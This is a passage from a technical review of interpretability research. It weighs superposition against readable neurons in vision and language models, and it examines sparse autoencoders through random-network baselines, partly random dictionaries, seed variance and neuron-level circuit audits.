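So later layers do use what these neurons carry about cars, but the disagreement is about how. Facing the camera could be a feature that helps the network recognise both cars and dogs, much as fur can help it recognise both cats and dogs. Superposition requires later neurons that pick out the particular pattern that cars produce across the group. Both accounts predict that removing whole neurons will make the network worse at recognising cars, so that experiment cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could instead compare the pattern for front-facing cars with the pattern for front-facing dogs, and remove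 only the difference. This should do little harm to car recognition if the neurons respond only to the symmetry of front-facing objects, and a lot if they encode cars specifically.

If Cammarata is right about this circuit, the general case for superposition may be weaker too. He says that it was the only such circuit he and Olah showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. That is a striking gap for a phenomenon that supposedly pervades neural networks. But it is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because much of the field stopped tracing circuits between neurons after 2020 and turned to sparse autoencoders. People who study the dictionaries these autoencoders learn are unlikely to come across a second circuit among the neurons.

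Other arguments for superposition do not depend on the car circuit in InceptionV1. One is the arithmetic of the toy model. Another is that a high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so a network can store extra features with little interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still treats a version of superposition that affects weights as a central obstacle to describing whole networks.

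*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which were conflated in the InceptionV1 case. If a layer's two neurons each respond to both lamps and beds, as in the earlier rotation example, both are polysemantic, but the layer has as many neurons as features, so nothing is in superposition. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't establish superposition, nor does explaining one away refute it.

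The answer may also differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in a transformer's residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not among its MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would produce too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the toy model remains a good description of the residual stream. The toy model's hidden numbers resemble a residual stream more than neurons because they can be negative and have no nonlinearity of their own.

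### Recursive generalization

Cammarata needs another explanation for neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, and he proposes recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to cases that resemble the ones it already covers, and then to cases that resemble those. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 高's visual example, a neuron for rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, to balls because they are also round, and to dogs because they are also found in flower fields, and it might eventually reach broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

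Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network can combine almost any features that rarely appear together, so an observer learns very little from the pairing. Under recursive generalization, the things on one neuron have a connected history, and copies of the network saved during training should show the links forming in order.

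Almost any two things can be connected in a few steps, so a person or language model told that a neuron responds to dogs and broccoli can probably invent a path between them. A fair test would mix real groups of images with groups drawn at random from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which to find the connection. If they found convincing paths for the random groups nearly as often, the paths would be weak evidence of a real connection. Saved copies of the network from training would provide stronger evidence, as long as the researcher predicted the intermediate steps before looking.

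*PURE* (2024) found polysemantic neurons in ResNets, a newer family of classifiers, and split each into several "virtual" neurons according to which earlier parts of the network drove it. The observation that different inputs reach a neuron by different routes can fit both views. Superposition would lead one to expect it, but a neuron that had grown offshoots would probably have separate routes for them as well.

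Cammarata's team also tried to force superposition to appear. As 高 describes it, they reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons remained readable, but they responded to a broader range of features. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten curve detectors with different orientations, and two others responded to various circles.

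A 48-fold reduction makes space scarce, but the toy model predicts that unrelated features will share space only when each of them is rare. Curves are among the most common things in photographs, though a curve of a particular orientation is much less common at any one position, which makes the experiment fairer than it first seems. A late layer, where the features are particular objects, would provide a harder test.

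### The retrained networks

Cammarata's strongest vision result concerns late layers. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and 高 puts the field's estimate at about 5%. Cammarata has now trained a version with the kind of architectural changes engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons are easily interpretable and that the rest of the network is broadly legible too.

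He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is difficult to reconcile with the original account of the dog neurons, on which a network that runs short of neurons should start to mix cars with things that rarely appear beside them. ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object, so that kind of sharing would have caused little confusion. If the small networks really merged only related objects, they saved space in a way that the simplest toy model leaves out, because its features are unrelated to each other.

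The rise from about 5% to 99% reflects changes to both the architecture and the tools. The new tools alone reportedly make much more of the original InceptionV1 interpretable. Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, although he can follow even its least legible neurons into "reasonable, adjacent territory". Both changes seem to matter, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

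The figure of 99 to 100% is Cammarata's own, and he states it without naming a panel of raters or a threshold for "easily interpretable". Zhou and colleagues did set a threshold in 2014, requiring a crowdworker's description to fit three-quarters of a neuron's top images. Cammarata is open about how much such figures depend on the standard. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" in one language model have one main job, but says the share varies with how far one looks into weak activations and with what one counts as one thing. The same must be true of a vision network. He has put the retrained network online for anyone to browse, so outsiders could settle much of this by describing a random sample of its neurons and testing whether the descriptions predict activations on new photographs.

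The last layer is also the easiest place to find readable neurons, because it sits next to the 1,000 labels and, in the original InceptionV1, has 1,024 neurons, enough for every class to have its own. A last-layer neuron for sports cars mostly reflects the labels, so it is weak evidence that concepts emerge without them. For emergence, the more interesting claim is that the middle of the network is readable too. A comparison with rotated axes, like the one Bau and colleagues ran on AlexNet, would help show whether individual neurons are more readable than other directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, includes random-direction baselines, but for a language model.

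Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if people believe networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want replications from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

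So far, most criticism has addressed the essay's wider conclusions or language models rather than 4e:55. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). All three could be right even if 4e:55 does detect a V. The more technical responses, such as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*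 (inneratom-ai, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), test language models. Cammarata concedes that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Inherent, engineered or a by-product

If the retrained networks are as legible as Cammarata says, their legibility seems best described as a by-product. Nobody added a term for it to the loss, and the engineers who developed the architectural changes wanted networks that learned better, so it is a poor example of engineered interpretability. But the original InceptionV1 had the same size and training data, and its late layers are messy, so ordinary training doesn't guarantee legibility either.

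Meta AI (2020) worried that neurons that respond to a single class might be by-products. Studying them might be like studying a car's exhaust to learn how the car moves, since exhaust is related to speed but doesn't propel the car. Cammarata is more hopeful. He regards the messy layers as a failure of learning, and 高 reports him as saying that better-performing models are easier to interpret, across older and newer convolutional networks and transformers. On this view, engineers will keep getting interpretability without designing for it as long as they keep improving their networks.

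Older experiments suggest a looser connection between accuracy and legibility. Batch normalization slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but reduced the number of concepts its neurons matched, and Leavitt and Morcos trained networks that were just as accurate with far less selective neurons. Neither study measured legibility in Cammarata's sense, and a neuron for V shapes might have scored badly in both. He could test the connection more directly by adding the architectural changes to InceptionV1 one at a time and measuring accuracy and legibility after each. His view would look much stronger if the two rose together every time. If most of the legibility came from one change that did little for accuracy, legibility would be an accident of that design, and a later architecture could lose it without a noticeable drop in performance.

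## Sparse dictionaries and untrained networks

If a network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition), people who read its neurons one at a time will miss many of those features. A sparse autoencoder searches for features along any direction in a layer and needs no list of labelled concepts. Starting in 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of readable features from language models, which looked like strong evidence that ordinary training produces concepts. Later work found that sparse autoencoders score nearly as well on several standard measures when the network, or part of the autoencoder, is random.

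### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large amount of text through a finished language model and record one layer's activations. They then train the autoencoder on these recordings and leave the language model unchanged. For each recorded vector x, the autoencoder makes two calculations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The first calculation, the encoder, uses a list of weights eᵢ and a constant cᵢ to compute the activity fᵢ of each dictionary entry i from x. The ReLU allows most entries to be off. The list of all the fᵢ is the sparse code. The second calculation, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its activity, adds up the results, and adds a constant b to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The dictionary usually has many times more entries than x has numbers.

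Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (2, 0) equals both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both codes reconstruct it perfectly, but their activities add up to 2 and 5, so the first has the lower penalty.

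The penalty also distorts the code slightly. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when f₁ is 1.8 instead of 2. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k most active entries for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

A dictionary entry is not necessarily a feature of the network, because the loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations and has no term for how the rest of the language model uses those activations.

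### The first large dictionaries

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script, which no single neuron tracked. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. When the researchers subtracted the entry's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

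One of the researchers also rated a sample of neurons and entries without knowing which were which. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's reduction of the loss.

About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had 34 million entries, although about 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. An average of fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the dictionary's training data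 contained only text. Many other entries each responded to the same concept in several languages.

Text already consists of recognisable words and subjects, so a dictionary might contain readable entries even if the network had learned nothing. Finding these concepts in the dictionary therefore doesn't prove that the language model had learned them, although that seemed likely because nobody had labelled them for the model or the autoencoder.

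### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared dictionaries for the trained models with dictionaries for four altered versions:

- **All weights random.** They replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix.
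- **Random except for the embeddings.** They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, and the matching weights at its output.
- **Step 0.** They used the original network as it was before training began.
- **Control.** They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

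A language model was used to score 100 entries from each dictionary. It read passages where an entry was active and described what the entry responded to. It then used that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones the entry responded to. A score of 0.5 is chance.

On the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The measures of reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern. Training dictionaries on ten times more text did not change the overall result in the two models where they tried it.

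In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The re-randomised networks also resembled the trained ones more than the step-0 networks did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights and re-randomising keeps the new size. One standard measure, the share of the language model's loss that a reconstruction recovers, means little for a random network because such a network predicts text very badly with or without the dictionary.

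The most informative exception is the number of different tokens an entry responds to. Entries in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. One entry from a step-0 network responded to "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a fully random network, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Such entries are easy to describe accurately, but they involve no concept beyond the token.

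### How sparse structure survives random weights

These entries exist because text is sparse before any network processes it. Each word is absent from most positions, and whenever a token does appear, it enters the network as the same vector. Heap and colleagues model such an input as

x = Dz + noise

Here z is a long list of features, most of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

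Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The list z hasn't changed. If it recorded that the word "papers" was present, it still does, but the direction for "papers" is now different. A dictionary trained on Wx can learn the new directions and recover the same features.

Real layers also contain nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through small random networks with ReLU. The sparse structure was still visible in the outputs, and in one example it was slightly sharper. They also found that random networks made unstructured noise look sparser, so some of the apparent structure could come from the architecture. They leave open whether preserving structure in the data or adding apparent structure matters more in transformers.

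The control suggests that sparsity alone is not enough for readability. It scored near chance because a word no longer had a consistent vector, so nothing in the activations could reliably track it. Some readable structure in language models therefore comes from the text and doesn't need training. This structure is "inherent" in a sense, but it is weak evidence for emergent concepts, because a dictionary entry for the word "papers" only repeats what is already visible in the input.

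### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

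A statistical correction was enough to fix the salmon result. Interpretability has a harder version of the problem, because a result can be far better than chance and still no better than the same analysis gives on a random network. The paper's remedy is to make that comparison explicit. Researchers choose a score, run the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network, and count the number K that score at least as well as the trained one. Then

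p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the randomised copies. A probe can often identify these properties from the words themselves, and random layers preserve much of the information about the words.

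A third experiment shows why the choice of baseline matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% at the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the geographic information the probes found was already in the embeddings. But the embeddings had also been trained, so the 45% may be learned too. Separating what training contributed from what can be predicted from the words' spelling or frequency would require a baseline that also randomises the embeddings.

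### Evidence that depends on training

Dictionaries may still find things a network has learned despite results like these, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim otherwise. Two dictionaries can have the same average score for different reasons. An entry for the single word "trainers" and an entry for the topic of economic development could both score 0.9, but only the second would suggest that the network had grouped different words by meaning. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained one's would also not measure how much structure the trained network had learned.

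The trained network differed in having some entries that responded to a wide variety of tokens and were still well described. In the random networks, such broad entries tended to have poor descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on it. Many of the dictionary's entries responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

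The effects on the model's output are stronger evidence. The autoencoder trains only on the activations, not on what later parts of the network do with them. When removing the Arabic entry specifically hurts predictions of Arabic text, that effect does not come from the dictionary's training loss, and a network with random output weights would not show it.

The reply to Heap and colleagues seems right that trained networks contain learned structure and that the usual scores fail to isolate it. But the second point weakens the case that typical entries are meaningful. Average interpretability scores were a large part of that case, and in large models they would be much the same if the network had learned nothing. The best causal evidence concerns a handful of entries that Bricken and colleagues chose because they were easy to check. It establishes that some emergent concepts exist, but doesn't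 show what fraction of a dictionary they make up.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with data built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them in each input. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of entries and level of sparsity.

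When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, although those three still explained about 67% of the variance. Recovering the features was therefore possible, but explained variance did not show which dictionaries had done it.

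The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with ones they had partly fixed at random values. A "frozen decoder" keeps its random directions throughout training. A "frozen encoder" keeps its random weights, which determine which inputs activate each entry. A "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

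They tested interpretability with automated descriptions, much as Heap and colleagues did. They also used sparse probing, which measures how well the single best entry predicts a concept such as positive sentiment, and causal editing, which tests whether changing the entries' activity can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The best partly random dictionary for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

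No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing (chance 0.50) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

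The frozen decoder came close on probing but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. "Nearly matched" is a fair summary of the best baselines, but across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. In this 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. But a soft-frozen direction could combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature, which would satisfy the constraint and give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, far more than chance would produce. Raising the required similarity to the random start to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to such a feature to about 0.3. With that tighter limit, editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68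 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the directions' freedom to move toward features.

The interpretability comparison is the least convincing of the three. The descriptions concern when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen dictionary had a fully trainable encoder. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

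All of these dictionaries analyse a trained network, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the network itself. If Gemma represents sentiment somewhere in a layer, some of 73,728 random directions will probably correlate with it. A random dictionary can therefore succeed on Gemma even if Gemma has learned a great deal of structure. This success does weaken the claim that the entries of a trained dictionary are the units the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

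### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary listed the network's own features, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

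The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for a small Pythia model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had reported more than 90% overlap.

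Shared entries were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones were also very easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

Runs may differ because the network has more features than the dictionary has entries, so each run finds a different sample. Larger dictionaries should then overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Their result doesn't rule this explanation out, because larger dictionaries may also need more training, and longer training did increase the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares small training runs with a run on 500 million tokens. On Gemma, a dictionary trained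 on 5 million tokens was close to the 500-million-token dictionary in reconstruction, but only 2% of its entries strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

Another explanation is that the dictionaries describe the same structure in different coordinates, just as two maps of the same town can have grids at different angles. Ghosh and colleagues cite two findings that support this. Different dictionaries cover similar spaces, even across language models, and the entries that change with the seed tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur. If this is right, training reliably produces the subspace, but the concepts an observer names inside it depend partly on the seed.

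*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. Comparison with untrained networks cannot solve it, because many different dictionaries might beat every random baseline. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and using more targeted interventions to narrow them down. For sparse autoencoders, this could mean training several with different seeds and relying mainly on the dictionary entries that recur. Neurons do not have this particular problem, because everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones.

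## Neurons in large language models

Neurons would be convenient units for explaining a language model if people could interpret them, but the evidence in 2023 suggested that people mostly could not. Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 points, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically found that about 1.7% of them were interpretable by its most lenient measure.

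In 2026, several groups reported nearly the opposite. Some of the change may come from newer models, since a one-layer network has to do all its MLP computation with a single set of neurons. Researchers also had better tools and asked better questions. The 2023 audits mainly described a neuron by the text that activates it, while most of the later work also examines how the neuron affects the rest of the model, so the percentages from 2023 and 2026 aren't directly comparable.

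### A small circuit for choosing a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how few neurons a model needs for one behaviour. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. They used a standard grammar test in which, for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", even though the nearest noun is plural. For each of the test's four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

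Their score, m, is the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one. They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all except circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(all) is the score of the intact model and m(none) is the score with every neuron fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the other neurons alone should score no higher than m(none). If the intact model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the other neurons alone 0.2, and m(none) is 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

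The second measure detects circuits that leave out redundant neurons. In the toy bird classifier, either of the two wing neurons is enough to keep the label "bird". A circuit with only one of them would look faithful if the experimenter checked only labels. But the classifier would also keep the label if that circuit were removed, which would show that the circuit was missing something.

Arora and colleagues came close to perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Two changes to earlier practice made this possible.

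One change was to measure activations at a different point. An MLP block computes its hidden activations, applies the nonlinearity, and then multiplies the result by a matrix called the down projection, which turns it into a vector the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used the block's output after this multiplication. But a single active neuron changes almost all of the 4,096 numbers in that output, so a circuit made of those numbers needs many of them to capture one neuron's effect. Measuring before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity gives the hidden activations a privileged basis, which the output lacks.

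The other change was a better way to estimate each neuron's importance. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually use gradients, which measure how much the score changes when an activation changes slightly. Arora and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, a common method that averages the gradient over several steps between a neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair. They then switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation that gives the same output on the current input.

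Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −1.28, the factor is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. The curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient assigns no credit to anything that helped produce z. RelP treats the factor as a constant 0.22, so it attributes the whole output, 0.22 × −1.28, to z. With RelP, circuits of neurons became about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder entries. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in RelP could have made the circuit worse but could not have inflated its test results.

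The result undermines one reason for preferring sparse autoencoders, the belief that only a learned dictionary could give small circuits. Neurons also represent the activations exactly, whereas a dictionary always leaves some of them unexplained. But the circuit covers only the MLP blocks. The attention parts of the model, which move information between token positions, ran as usual. Choosing between two forms of a verb is also a very narrow behaviour.

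Arora and colleagues studied harder questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" They found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. In this case, people could identify what parts of the circuit did as well as count its neurons.

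### One main job

A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Cammarata addressed this in October 2026 with an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts "poles" instead of neurons, because in most current language models a neuron's activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and g and u are its two weight vectors. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may serve different functions, so each sign counts as one pole.

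Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary. In smaller samples that he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

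The number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends heavily on the method used to count them. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so including the weak activations gives a higher count. Its other, seemingly unrelated jobs often turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the text before each activation.

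This may well be the right description of the neuron. But if investigators can keep revising a description until it fits all the evidence, very few neurons will fail the test. Investigators can guard against this by settling on a description first and then using it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

Tigges and colleagues ran tests of this kind in November 2026 on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so each token uses only about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion weights.

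They began by checking how many activations the model needs. In the experts that the router chose, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2.0 would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%. This matters for readability because descriptions tend to be least precise for weak activations. If a model hardly uses those activations, a description can leave them out and still cover most of what the neuron contributes.

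Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by function can give a lower count than grouping by topic, because passages on different subjects may involve the same computation. The researchers deliberately grouped by function, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

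They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison. The description "the Titanic" is enough to tell a passage about the shipwreck from a recipe, but testing whether the description is precise would require a passage about another shipwreck.

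The accuracy would also mean less for a rarely active neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

A more demanding test was to simulate the neuron. Using only the description, a model estimated the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. This undid 73% of the increase in loss from ablation that a perfect simulation could have undone in the test. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the description would undo about 0.006. This is a good result for a description of only a sentence or two. It is less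 clear what would happen if thousands of neurons were replaced with their descriptions at once, because the errors could accumulate from layer to layer.

The simulation also partly answers a doubt raised by the work on untrained networks. Heap and colleagues found that automated descriptions of dictionary entries can score well even when the network is random, because an entry that tracks one word is easy to predict. The same objection may apply to the 95% figure. It applies much less to the 73% figure, because a random network predicts text so badly that ablating one of its neurons would cause no consistent damage that a description could repair.

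### What a neuron adds

An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used this fact to study neurons by their outputs, reading each neuron's vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian measures how much each number in one part of a network changes when each number in an earlier part changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

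One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" in text about two very different subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Someone who examined only the neuron's inputs would probably call it polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron is active, of the kind researchers had relied on for years, did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their standard is much narrower than the one behind the 2023 audits. It counts the "John" neuron as having one meaning, although the texts that activate it have almost nothing else in common. The standard seems reasonable for studying what a neuron passes to the rest of the model, but predicting when the neuron will be active still requires a description of its inputs.

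The 1% figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt the average, and they have built an improved lens that mostly discards the worst ones. If the original lens showed only the stronger of two concepts in a neuron's vector, the true rate of mixtures would be higher.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps answer an old objection that a concept might have a different code in each layer and people would have to learn them all.

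Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation of how the model recalls the fact can therefore be readable, though it won't be short because it has to cover many neurons.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, measuring the fewest neurons per token that kept each model's loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

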